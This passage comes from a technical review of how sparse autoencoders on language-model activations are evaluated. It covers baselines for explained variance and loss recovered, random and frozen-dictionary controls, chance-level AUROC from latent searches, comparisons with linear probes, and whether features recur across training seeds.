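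The size of the difference depends on the outlier severity $\gamma$. The average squared length of an activation is $\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \lVert\sigma\rVert^2$, and predicting the mean leaves an average squared error of $\lVert\sigma\rVert^2$. Against a baseline of zeros, predicting the mean for every input therefore scores

$$1 - \frac{\lVert\sigma\rVert^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \lVert\sigma\rVert^2} = \frac{\gamma^2}{1+\gamma^2}.$$

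An SAE can score well with its decoder offset alone, without any latent firing, if the score is the fraction of the activations' total squared norm that it explains. An offset equal to the mean activation explains $\gamma^2/(1+\gamma^2)$ of that total, where $\gamma$ is the norm of the mean divided by the root-mean-square distance of the activations from it. This fraction is 50% when $\gamma$ is 1, 90% when it is 3, and 96% when it is 5. At a $\gamma$ of 10, which last-token activations from a single template might have, it is 99%.

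A score $S_0$ against zeros converts to a score against the mean by

$$1 - (1+\gamma^2)(1 - S_0).$$

When $\gamma$ is 5, a reconstruction that scores 98% against a baseline of zeros scores only 48% against a baseline of the mean. The conversion works only if $\gamma$ is computed on the same activations as the score, without the normalisation that Simon and colleagues apply first.

The choice of mean for the baseline also matters. If the test data are refusals and the mean comes from web text, the baseline's error includes the distance between the two datasets, which an SAE trained on refusals removes with its offset. Using the mean of the test set avoids this. For templated prompts with an activation at every token, the mean at each token position is a stricter baseline because it already accounts for the template's fixed words. An SAE that beats the overall mean but not the position means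 may have learned little beyond the template.

### When one direction carries most of the variance

Even with the right baseline, explained variance weights each direction by its variance. Language models often produce massive activations, extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few tokens, which can place most of the variance along the first principal component. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained TopK SAEs with 64 active latents on several models and measured how well the SAEs reconstructed everything else.

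If the first component carries a share $w$ of the variance, the unexplained fraction $U$ splits into two parts:

$$U_{\text{total}} = w\,U_{\text{first}} + (1-w)\,U_{\text{rest}}.$$

The SAEs reconstructed the first component almost perfectly, so $U_{\text{total}}$ was close to $(1-w)\,U_{\text{rest}}$. The table shows explained variance on held-out encyclopedia text.

| Model | Variance along the first component | Explained variance | Explained variance outside the first component |
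|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 95.3% | 79.2% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 98.0% | 88.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.2% | 74.5% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.6% | 85.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 67.0% |

The SAE on Qwen has the highest score in the third column and the lowest in the fourth. Small changes in such a high score can also matter a lot. When Delisle and Tan removed the first component before training and added it back to the reconstruction, Qwen's explained variance rose by about 0.01 percentage points, but the extra loss from using the reconstruction in the model fell by 44%.

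Massive activations may be less of a problem in a dataset of last-token activations, because they often occur at the first token. Leaving out the first token reduced the first component's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, though it was still 99.7% in Qwen. Narrow data can have other dominant directions, such as the difference between two templates. The same split works for any direction, so a researcher can also measure how well the SAE reconstructs the one they care about. If $d$ is the refusal direction, scaled to length one, the explained variance along it is

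$$1 - \frac{\sum_i \big(d\cdot(x_i-\hat{x}_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i \big(d\cdot(x_i-\bar{x})\big)^2}.$$

If refusal accounts for 1% of the variance in the dataset, an SAE can miss it completely and still score 99% overall.

### Comparing with principal components

Narrow activations often vary along only a few directions, so a few principal components can reconstruct them well. Suppose each component carries half as much variance as the one before it. The effective rank is then 4, five components explain 97% of the variance, and ten explain 99.9%. An SAE with ten active latents that explains 99% of the variance would reconstruct these activations worse than ten principal components.

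Delisle and Tan include two versions of this comparison. The fixed version uses the same 64 components for every activation. The adaptive version picks the 64 components with the largest squared values for each activation. Both versions leave out the first component, and their scores exclude the variance along it.

| Model | 64 fixed components | 64 adaptive components | SAE with 64 active latents |
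|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46% | 64% | 86% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 41% | 53% | 68% |

On broad text, the SAEs clearly do better than both. The margin could be much smaller on narrow data, and a published score alone doesn't show whether there is any margin.

The adaptive version is the fairer comparison because an SAE can also use different latents for each activation. The SAE still has an advantage, since it might have 16,384 latents while activations of length 2,304 have at most 2,304 principal components, so narrowly beating the adaptive version is unimpressive. Researchers should report both versions, with the number of components equal to the SAE's L0. They should fit the components on the training prompts and test them on the same held-out prompts as the SAE, because principal components can also overfit a small dataset.

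If the SAE only matches the principal components, its latents may still be meaningful, but its explained variance is no evidence that they are.

### Loss recovered and the cost of zeroing an activation

Loss recovered measures the effect on the model's predictions, so it gives less weight to variance that barely affects them. But the baseline is usually the loss with the activation set to zero, which can damage predictions so badly that even a flawed reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE on GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss, yet with its reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

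The refusal study by Kissane and colleagues shows how the baseline makes differences between SAEs look smaller. They tested the chat SAE and the web-text SAE on both chat data and web text. The loss increase is the model's loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations, minus the loss of the unmodified model.

| SAE trained on | Tested on | L0 | Loss recovered | Loss increase | Explained variance |
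|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 57 | 96.18% | 0.390 | 81.16% |
| Web text | Chat | 75 | 95.07% | 0.502 | 75.42% |
| Chat | Web text | 71 | 93.66% | 0.616 | 74.15% |
| Web text | Web text | 63 | 97.11% | 0.280 | 80.81% |

On chat data, the two SAEs differ by about one percentage point in loss recovered, but the web-text SAE's loss increase is 29% larger. The definition of loss recovered explains why:

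$$H_0 - H_{\text{orig}} = \frac{\text{loss increase}}{1 - \text{loss recovered}} = \frac{0.390}{0.0382} \approx 10.2.$$

The web-text SAE's figures give the same gap. Zeroing the activation raises the loss by about 10.2, so adding 0.1 to the loss lowers the score by only one point. If the loss uses natural logarithms, the chat SAE reduces the typical probability of the correct next token by 32% and the web-text SAE reduces it by 39%.

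The gap also varies between models and datasets, which makes scores hard to compare. Kissane and colleagues trained another web-text SAE on the base version of the model. On web text, it recovered 98.07% of the loss, with a loss increase of 0.274. The chat-model SAE in the last row of the table recovered 97.11%, with an increase of 0.280. The increases are almost the same, but the scores differ because zeroing the activation raised the base model's loss by about 14.2, compared with 9.7 for the chat model.

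Each SAE did worse on the kind of data it wasn't trained on, even though it used more latents there. On web text, the chat SAE's loss increase was 2.2 times the web-text SAE's, and its explained variance was about seven points lower than on chat. An SAE trained on only a few thousand prompts could easily do much worse outside its training distribution.

The figures are averages over only 20 passages of 2,048 tokens and have no error bars, so small differences may be noise. Kissane and colleagues call these measures coarse, and their tests on the refusal direction showed a much clearer difference between the two SAEs.

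On narrow data, replacing every activation with the dataset's mean is a better baseline than the usual one, which replaces activations with zero. Suppose using the mean raises the loss by 1 and using zero raises it by 10. An SAE that outputs only its offset, set to the mean, would then recover 90% of the loss against the zero baseline and none against the mean baseline. The raw loss increase should accompany either percentage, because it doesn't depend on a baseline.

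### Measuring loss where the behaviour occurs

Loss recovered is normally an average over all tokens, most of which may have nothing to do with the behaviour under study. Suppose a chat transcript has 100 tokens, and the model's decision to refuse shows up in the first token of its reply. With the reconstruction in place, the loss rises by 3 on that token and by 0.05 on each of the others. The average increase is

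$$\frac{3 + 99 \times 0.05}{100} \approx 0.08.$$

If zeroing the activation raises the loss by 10, the SAE recovers 99.2% of the loss. But the model gives the first token of the refusal only a twentieth of its original probability. The SAE has lost most of what the researcher wanted to study, though the average loss barely changes.

The loss should therefore also be averaged over just the tokens where the behaviour occurs. For refusals, these might be the first few tokens of the reply, and for the templated name task, the token that should be the indirect object's name.

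If the dataset contains only prompts, no token follows the last one, so the ordinary loss can't be computed at that position. The researcher can instead compare the model's predictions with and without the reconstruction. Gao and colleagues do this with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the reconstruction changes the full set of next-token probabilities. An SAE trained only on last-token activations should replace only those activations in this test.

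A low loss at these tokens shows that the reconstruction preserves the behaviour, but an SAE that copies activations through hundreds of latents would also achieve a low loss.

### High scores without the true features

An SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the right directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using synthetic activations made from known features. The features were 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, and each activation combined an average of 20 of them. Some features were active on about one activation in 16, others on fewer than one in 300,000. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the true number of features and the average number active at once.

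All four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7–9% of the features, while TopK recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common ones.

The features' unequal frequencies explain much of this result. Under the distribution Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features should account for about 55% of all feature occurrences, so an SAE can explain roughly half the variance with correct latents for those features alone. The rest of the score probably comes mostly from latents that match no feature.

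A second experiment made all the features equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but the other three SAE types recovered almost none while still explaining about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. With 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space, many combinations of 20 directions come close to any activation, so an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well without learning the correct directions. SAEs with randomly chosen, frozen directions can also score fairly well on real models.

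The setup makes several assumptions that affect how far the result applies:

- The features are independent, whereas concepts in real text occur together. Korznikov and colleagues argue that SAEs that fail in this simpler setting would only find a realistic one harder.
- The features are exactly linear, and the researchers know how many there are and how many are active at once. Nobody knows this for a real model.
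- The features are unusually crowded. O'Neill and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, cite a condition from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. To identify $K$ active features out of $N$, the number of dimensions must be at least of the order of $K \ln(N/K)$. Here that is about 101, and there are 100 dimensions. For 50 active features out of 16,384 it is about 290, far below the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B.

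The crowding may make the synthetic task harder than a real one, but it can't fully explain the failures, because TopK found nearly every direction when the features were equally common. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a sparse autoencoder can explain 71% of the variance with a mostly wrong dictionary, but the 7–9% figure is not an estimate for real models.

TopK may not be the right choice for real activations. Korznikov and colleagues found that its advantage did not carry over to Gemma-2-2B, which they attribute to the simplified setup.

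### Whether better reconstruction means a better dictionary

Evidence is mixed on whether, of two SAEs, the one with better reconstruction usually has better latents. Korznikov and colleagues repeated their test on the synthetic data from *SynthSAEBench*, which has correlated and hierarchical features. At an L0 of 20, the four SAE types ranked in the same order on explained variance and feature recovery. TopK came first, with 90% explained variance and an average best-match similarity of 0.64, and Matryoshka came last, with 77% and 0.31.

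The experiments in *SynthSAEBench* itself gave a different ranking. Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best despite poor explained variance. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, explained the most variance but recovered the features poorly. When the researchers made the features overlap more, these SAEs explained more variance and recovered the features less well.

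The two papers used different training settings, which may explain the disagreement about Matryoshka SAEs. Either way, explained variance does not reliably rank SAEs of different types.

*SynthSAEBench* also reports that stronger correlations between features raised explained variance but made the latents slightly less accurate at detecting individual features. This fits the earlier finding that SAEs can lower their error by mixing features that occur together. Concepts in a narrow dataset probably occur together more often than in broad text, so a high score on narrow data may partly reflect this mixing.

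Reconstruction error is at least very consistent. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tracked SAEs through training and found that squared error separated them more clearly and steadily than any other quality measure tested. That makes it useful for spotting a failed training run or checking whether training has levelled off. But a consistent measure does not necessarily track whether the latents match features.

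### Why L0 must accompany every score

A researcher can raise explained variance by allowing more active latents (a higher L0). In Delisle and Tan's experiments on GPT-2, an SAE with 3,072 latents explained about 82% of the variance outside the first component with 32 active latents, 85% with 64 and 89% with 128. Doubling the width at 64 active latents raised the score from 85% to 87%. Scores therefore can't be compared unless L0 and width are reported with them.

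For example, the explained variance of 99.78% on test photographs in Sharma's aircraft study looks excellent. Sharma subtracted the mean activation before training, so that offset can't explain the score.

The paper doesn't report L0, latent densities or the number of dead latents, so a reader can't tell whether a typical activation uses 20 of the 8,192 latents or 2,000. The score would be remarkable with 20 latents but not with 2,000, since the activations have only 768 dimensions.

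In the study's ablations, suppressing any one of eight selected latents across a whole image never changed the classifier's prediction. Sharma suggests, plausibly, that the classifier combines evidence from many features. But the same result would follow if the SAE spread each feature over many latents. L0 would help distinguish the two explanations.

A comparison with principal components would also help. The SAE's inputs come from the final feature stage of a classifier that only has to distinguish 70 aircraft families. These activations may vary mostly along several dozen directions. If so, 70 principal components could reconstruct them almost as well as the SAE does.

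Since the SAE made 100 passes over the training photographs, its score on them would be useful too, next to the test score.

### The minimum to report

The following numbers are enough to judge how well an SAE reconstructs its activations, and most take a few minutes to compute on a small dataset.

| What to report | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Amount of data | Distinct activations, independent prompts and passes for the training set; distinct activations and independent prompts for the test set |
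| Sparsity and size | Width, L0 on training and test prompts, and the numbers of dead and dense latents |
| Explained variance | On training and held-out prompts, against the mean of each set, with the squared error alongside |
| Dominant directions | The first component's share of the variance, and explained variance outside it |
| Principal components | Explained variance of fixed and adaptive components on the same held-out prompts, with as many components as the SAE's L0 |
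| Effect on the model | The raw loss increase or change in predictions, over all tokens and over those where the behaviour occurs |
| Baseline for that effect | The same measurements after replacing each activation with the dataset's mean |
| Other data | L0, explained variance and loss increase on contrasting examples and on broad text |

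## Comparing the dictionary with random and simple baselines

Besides reconstruction, researchers report how well a language model can describe the latents, how well a few latents predict a label, and whether editing latents changes the model's behaviour. These scores seem closer to meaning than explained variance does, but they also need a baseline. A score $s$ favours the idea that the SAE has learned the model's features by the factor

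$$\frac{P(s \mid \text{the SAE learned them})}{P(s \mid \text{it did not})}.$$

A dictionary's score is no evidence of learning if a dictionary that could not have learned the features scores just as well. Makelov and colleagues made this comparison using a control SAE whose decoder they froze at random values, and their task SAEs clearly outperformed it.

### Freezing parts of the SAE

Korznikov and colleagues applied the same idea to ordinary SAEs on real language models. They trained three restricted versions next to each full SAE:

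- With a frozen decoder, the decoder directions keep their random starting values and the encoder learns to use them.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each decoder direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random start must stay at 0.8 or more.
- With a frozen encoder, each latent fires according to a random projection of the activation, and only the decoder learns.

The experiments used two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, with 500 million tokens per SAE and 73,728 latents on the Gemma model. The automated interpretability score was computed for 200 latents from each SAE, with 100 test passages per latent. Sparse probing measured how well the single best latent predicted labels such as a person's profession or the language of a text. Causal editing transferred latent values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit changes the model's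 answer for the country Paris is in to Japan but leaves its answer for the language spoken there as French.

In the headline results, the baselines score 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for full SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. However, the probing and editing figures come from different baselines. The table shows averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

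| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No baseline matches the full SAE in every column. Across all models and layers, the full SAEs were significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three seeds, a difference has to be large to reach significance, so the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the baselines and the full SAEs are equally good.

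Some of the similarity arises because the tests can't reliably detect small differences. Chanin ran the same probing benchmark five times on one unchanged SAE and calculated that a gap of less than about 0.035 between two single runs is unreliable. The gap between 0.69 and 0.72 is smaller than that, although averaging over seeds makes small gaps easier to detect. A newer version of the benchmark, with 113 datasets instead of five, can detect a gap of 0.004.

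An edit that does nothing scores about 0.5 on the editing test, because the score averages how often an edit changes the intended attribute and how often it leaves the others alone. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen-decoder SAE failed completely, with an explained variance of zero and probing at chance, and still scored 0.485 on editing. The full SAEs there scored only about 0.53, so the test can't show much about any SAE on that layer.

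### What the frozen SAEs could still learn

The three baselines use different amounts of information about the data. Interpretability and probing scores depend only on when the latents fire, which the encoder determines. An SAE with a frozen decoder can still learn when its latents should fire, so its good probing score shows that the test doesn't require correct decoder directions, but not that it requires no learning. The best frozen decoders also contained some information about the data, because Korznikov and colleagues drew the random directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations.

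The frozen encoder is the stricter baseline for claims about when a latent fires, and it did worse. Only about 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, while the full SAE's average score was 0.90.

The soft-frozen decoder has more freedom than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of

$$\sqrt{1-0.8^2} = 0.6$$

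to any chosen feature perpendicular to that starting point. By chance, the similarity would be only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has almost no chance of lying within the range of directions the decoder can reach, but a latent doesn't have to reach a feature exactly to be useful for editing it.

They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which reduces the possible similarity to about 0.31. The one-latent probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64, and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. This is better evidence for their main point, because it shows that high scores on these tests don't require accurate decoder directions.

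In the preprint abstract, Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In the conference abstract, they conclude only that current metrics can't establish that SAEs have learned meaningful features. The experiments support the more cautious claim, because a full SAE may have learned many real features that don't improve its scores on these tests. The researchers also describe their findings as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs.

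All three baselines take little compute on a small dataset. They should have the same data, width, L0, number of steps and seeds as the real SAE. The comparison has to use held-out prompts, because even an SAE with a frozen encoder may reconstruct the training set perfectly. With 16,384 latents and 2,000 training activations, its decoder can map each vector of latent values back to its activation exactly if the 2,000 vectors are linearly independent.

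One of Chanin's control SAEs is made by shuffling a trained SAE's decoder directions among its latents, which requires no further training. Each latent fires as before but adds another latent's direction. If an editing result still holds after the shuffle, it doesn't depend on what the latents represent.

### SAEs trained on random transformers

A null comparison can also randomise the language model instead of the SAE. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on random copies of them. They made some copies by replacing the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and either kept the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input) or randomised them too. Another copy was the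 model before its first training step. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, even if that token had appeared before.

They then computed automated interpretability scores for 100 latents from each SAE. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control's scores were close to chance.

This is possible because text is already sparse before a model processes it. Suppose the input to a layer is $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are directions for words and $z$ is a sparse list of which words are present. A random weight matrix $W$ turns it into

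$$Wx = (WD)\,z.$$

A random linear network changes the directions that represent the words but preserves the sparse list of which words are present, so an SAE can still find a latent for each word. Real transformers are not linear, and in toy experiments Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks may increase sparsity. They leave open whether preserved or increased sparsity explains their results.

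However, the latents from the random models were simpler. To measure this, Heap and colleagues took the examples that activate a latent most strongly and calculated the share $q_t$ of its total activation that falls on each distinct token $t$. The entropy $-\sum_t q_t \ln q_t$ is zero if the latent fires on only one token and rises as its activation spreads over more tokens. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if the latents became more abstract, but stayed low in the random models.

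Random and trained models do not always score similarly. In small models such as Pythia-70M, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones, and Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability scores separated trained from random one-layer models. Earlier work on chess found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. A useful chess concept, such as a fork, may not appear as a sparse pattern in the input, in which case a random network would have no such structure to pass on.

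Heap and colleagues show that an SAE can get a high average interpretability score even when its latents merely detect words. They do not claim that SAEs on trained models find nothing more than SAEs on random ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also reports high scores for SAEs on a random version of GPT-2, but found that the latents of those SAEs did not recur across seeds.

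A baseline SAE trained on a randomly initialised model is important for narrow datasets because their groups often differ in vocabulary. Harmful requests contain words such as "bomb", and attention carries information about earlier words to the last token even in a random transformer. An SAE trained on the random model could therefore have a latent that separates harmful from harmless requests. If it separates them as well as the latent from the trained model does, the separation isn't evidence that the trained model recognises harm. Token entropy can't show whether a last-token latent reflects more than vocabulary, because the last token may be the same in every prompt.

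### Choosing the best of 16,384 latents

Researchers often look for a behaviour's latent by searching all the latents for the one that best separates two groups of prompts. They usually measure separation by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example has a higher latent value than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. An uninformative latent has an expected AUROC of 0.5, but the best of many uninformative latents can score much higher.

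With $n_1$ positive and $n_0$ negative prompts and no ties, the AUROC of an uninformative latent varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_0+1}{12\,n_1 n_0}}.$$

With 100 prompts per group, the standard deviation is about 0.041. The largest of 16,384 independent draws from a normal distribution is typically 3.95 standard deviations above the mean, so the best latent scores about $0.5 + 3.95 \times 0.041 \approx 0.66$.

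| Prompts per group | Best of 128 latents, by chance | Best of 16,384 latents, by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

Adding prompts helps far more than reducing the width. The chance scores are slightly higher if the researcher also accepts latents that fire more on the negative group.

Real latents don't meet the assumptions. They are correlated, which makes the number of independent candidates smaller than the width, and most of them are zero on most prompts, which creates ties. If a latent fires on only five of 20 positive prompts and on no negative ones, its AUROC is just 0.625. The true chance level for a sparse dictionary may therefore be well below the table's values, and the simplest way to find it is to shuffle the labels:

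1. Run the search with the real labels and record the best AUROC.
2. Shuffle the labels among the prompts and repeat the whole search.
3. Do this $B$ times, for example 999, and count the number of shuffles $b$ whose best score is at least as high as the real one.
4. Calculate the p-value, $(1+b)/(1+B)$.

The whole search includes every choice that depended on the labels. A researcher who tried ten layers and five widths and reported the best latent has to repeat all 50 searches on every shuffle. The SAEs don't need retraining if their training never used the labels.

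The shuffling should also preserve the structure of the dataset. If the dataset has an activation for every token, all the tokens in a prompt must get the same shuffled label. If each harmful prompt has a harmless counterpart, the researcher should swap labels only within pairs. Near-copies of a prompt should be relabeled as a group.

A low p-value shows that the association is unlikely to be chance, but the best AUROC from the search is still an overestimate of how well the latent works. To get a better estimate, the researcher should fix the choice of latent and then test it on fresh prompts that were not used in the search or to train the SAE. Because this tests only one latent, an uninformative one would exceed an AUROC of 0.58 only about 2.5% of the time with 100 fresh prompts per group.

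Neither remedy shows that training the SAE was necessary. A random direction also captures part of any real difference between two groups, and the best of many random directions may capture a lot of it. Suppose the group means are four standard deviations apart. If the activations vary equally across 2,304 dimensions, the best of 16,384 random directions has a cosine similarity of about 0.08 with the difference between the means, which gives an AUROC of 0.59. If they vary equally across only 50 dimensions, the similarity is about 0.52 and the AUROC is 0.93. Activations from a narrow task often vary in few directions, so a random dictionary may be a much stronger baseline on a task-specific dataset than on web text.

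A latent can pass all these tests and still track something other than the intended concept. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a latent that distinguished AI-written from human-written text with an AUROC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on punctuation. The AI texts in the dataset more often ended with a full stop, while the human texts more often ended with a space. Fresh examples from the same source would also show that difference.

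### Linear probes and other simple classifiers

Random baselines test whether a score requires learning. Comparing the SAE with simple methods tests whether it requires an SAE.

Kantamneni and colleagues made this comparison on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a headline appeared on a front page. They used activations from the last token of each text, mostly from Gemma-2-9B. For the SAE probes, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. The baselines used the raw activations and included logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, decision trees and a small neural network.

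To avoid choosing winners on the test data, they simulated a researcher who tries every method and keeps the one with the best validation score. They then compared the test scores with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, the researcher chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks when they were available, and the average test score fell slightly because the extra candidates made it easier to pick the wrong one.

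The researchers expected SAEs to help most in difficult conditions, where a small set of meaningful latents might prevent overfitting. But SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement when data was scarce (2 to 1,024 training examples) or classes were unbalanced. In direct comparisons, they performed worse than logistic regression when labels were randomly flipped and when the test data came from a different distribution than the training data.

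The choice of baseline also changed how well SAEs appeared to perform. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes on the last token beat the baselines on only 2.2% of datasets. The share rose to 19.6% when they instead used each latent's highest value across all tokens, as Bricken, Marcus and colleagues had done for their harmful-prompt classifiers. But the baselines still used only the last token. Adding a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to reduced the share to 8.7%.

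The strongest result in favour of SAEs came from a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, many of them wrongly. On the mislabelled sentences, a single latent for ungrammatical text agreed with the corrected labels more often than logistic regression did. But logistic regression could also reveal that the dataset contained errors, so the researchers didn't need an SAE to discover this.

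All of these SAEs were trained on broad text, so the study doesn't show whether an SAE trained on the task's own data would do better. Such an SAE would still have to beat a linear probe. Before thresholding, a latent's value is a linear function of the activation, which the probe can also learn. The SAE can only help a classifier with little data find better directions, and an SAE trained on the same few examples has little extra information for this.

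### What losing to a probe means

Smith and colleagues obtained similar results on harmful requests. Discussing those results, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that these experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few sensible concepts, which is a question about classifiers more than about SAEs. In Marks's view, they don't test whether SAEs decompose activations well, because even a perfect decomposition into understandable concepts might not give sparse probes that generalise much better than ordinary ones.

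One of the researchers behind the results replied that a slightly worse SAE probe would have been acceptable, but a large gap suggests that the SAE failed to find the right concept. The researcher acknowledged that harmful intent might not be a single concept for the model. Another participant suggested that the model may use a concept that almost matches the human label, in which case a latent that represents this concept perfectly would perform worse than a probe trained on the label itself.

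When a probe outperforms a dictionary, the probing score is no longer evidence for the dictionary, although Marks is right that this doesn't prove the dictionary wrong.

The objection also suggests a more informative test. A researcher could use human labels of whether requests are harmful to select a latent and train a probe, then apply both to new requests where the model's behaviour disagrees with the label, such as harmless requests that it refuses. If the latent represents the model's own concept, it should predict the refusals better than the probe.

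### Baselines that need no labels, and baselines for steering

For an SAE meant to discover unlabelled concepts, principal components and the model's raw dimensions are fairer baselines than a linear probe. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) tested an untrained dictionary built from the raw dimensions of Gemma 3 4B. With 50 dictionary entries per probe, it matched the Gemma Scope SAEs at three of the four layers tested. At one of those layers, it also matched them with a single entry, scoring 0.795 against 0.797.

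As with reconstruction, these baselines should be as sparse as the SAE. A simple way to do this is to keep only the principal component scores or raw dimensions whose absolute value exceeds a threshold and set the rest to zero, with the threshold chosen on the training data so that the average number of active entries equals the SAE's L0. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026), which studies a model of patients' disease histories, compares its SAE with baselines of this kind and with random dictionaries. It acknowledges that the comparison can't show an advantage at equal sparsity, because its final SAE had 18.3 active latents on average and the baselines only about 14.

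The difference of means is the natural baseline for steering. Kendiukhov (2026), in *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*, studied a model that estimates properties of galaxies from images and from a map of where a survey detected objects. Shifting the map made the model underestimate a galaxy's brightness, and Kendiukhov tried to undo the error by adding a direction to the model's activations. Directions from 15 SAEs restored between 26% and 75% of the lost brightness, and 13 of the 15 did worse than the difference of means. SAEs with better reconstruction were not reliably better for steering.

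Such experiments need a random direction of the same length as a control. In a separate test, the difference of means restored 46% of the lost brightness, and a random direction restored 5%. When Kendiukhov doubled the strength, they restored 89% and 66%, so most of the effect no longer depended on the choice of direction.

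## Whether the same features return with another seed or more data

A latent can beat all these baselines and still depend on the random seed used in training. If it matches a feature of the model, a second SAE trained from different starting weights, or on a different sample of similar text, should usually contain it too.

### Matching latents one to one

Latents have no fixed order, so latent 12 in one SAE may correspond to latent 900 in another. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, pair the latents of two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They run it once on the cosine similarities between decoder directions and once on those between encoder directions. A latent counts as shared if it gets the same partner both times and both similarities are at least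 0.7.

Here is an example with three latents per SAE. Each cell gives the decoder similarity, then the encoder similarity.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95, 0.90 | 0.20, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.05 |
| A2 | 0.15, 0.10 | 0.80, 0.35 | 0.75, 0.60 |
| A3 | 0.10, 0.05 | 0.78, 0.74 | 0.30, 0.20 |

A2 and A3 are both closest to B2 by decoder similarity, but B2 can be matched with only one of them. Pairing A1 with B1, A2 with B3 and A3 with B2 gives the highest total decoder similarity, 2.48. Matching by encoder similarity gives the same pairs, but the encoder similarity of A2 and B3 is only 0.60, too low for that pair to count as shared, so two of the three latents are shared.

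Some researchers match each latent to its nearest neighbour in the other SAE, even if several latents share the same match. This hardly changes the result on large SAEs, but it could matter more on narrow data, because ten latents that split one concept could all match a single latent.

Latents with similar decoder directions may behave differently, so it is worth checking whether matched latents fire on the same held-out tokens. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two latents can have identical decoder directions and never fire together, or perpendicular directions and always fire together. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* a median correlation of 0.90 between the activations of matched latents, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match.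 *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends also reporting how many matched pairs pass a test of their effect on the model's output.

### How much depends on the seed

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The SAEs differed only in their starting weights but shared just 42% of their latents. After seven more seeds were added, about 35% of an average SAE's latents still had no match in any of the other eight. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B with different seeds, shared only 30%.

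Latents that appeared in several runs had higher interpretability scores on average, but some unmatched latents were also easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.87, although its similarity to the latent it was paired with in the other SAE was only 0.10. A latent's absence from a second run is therefore weak evidence that it is meaningless, since each run may miss some real features.

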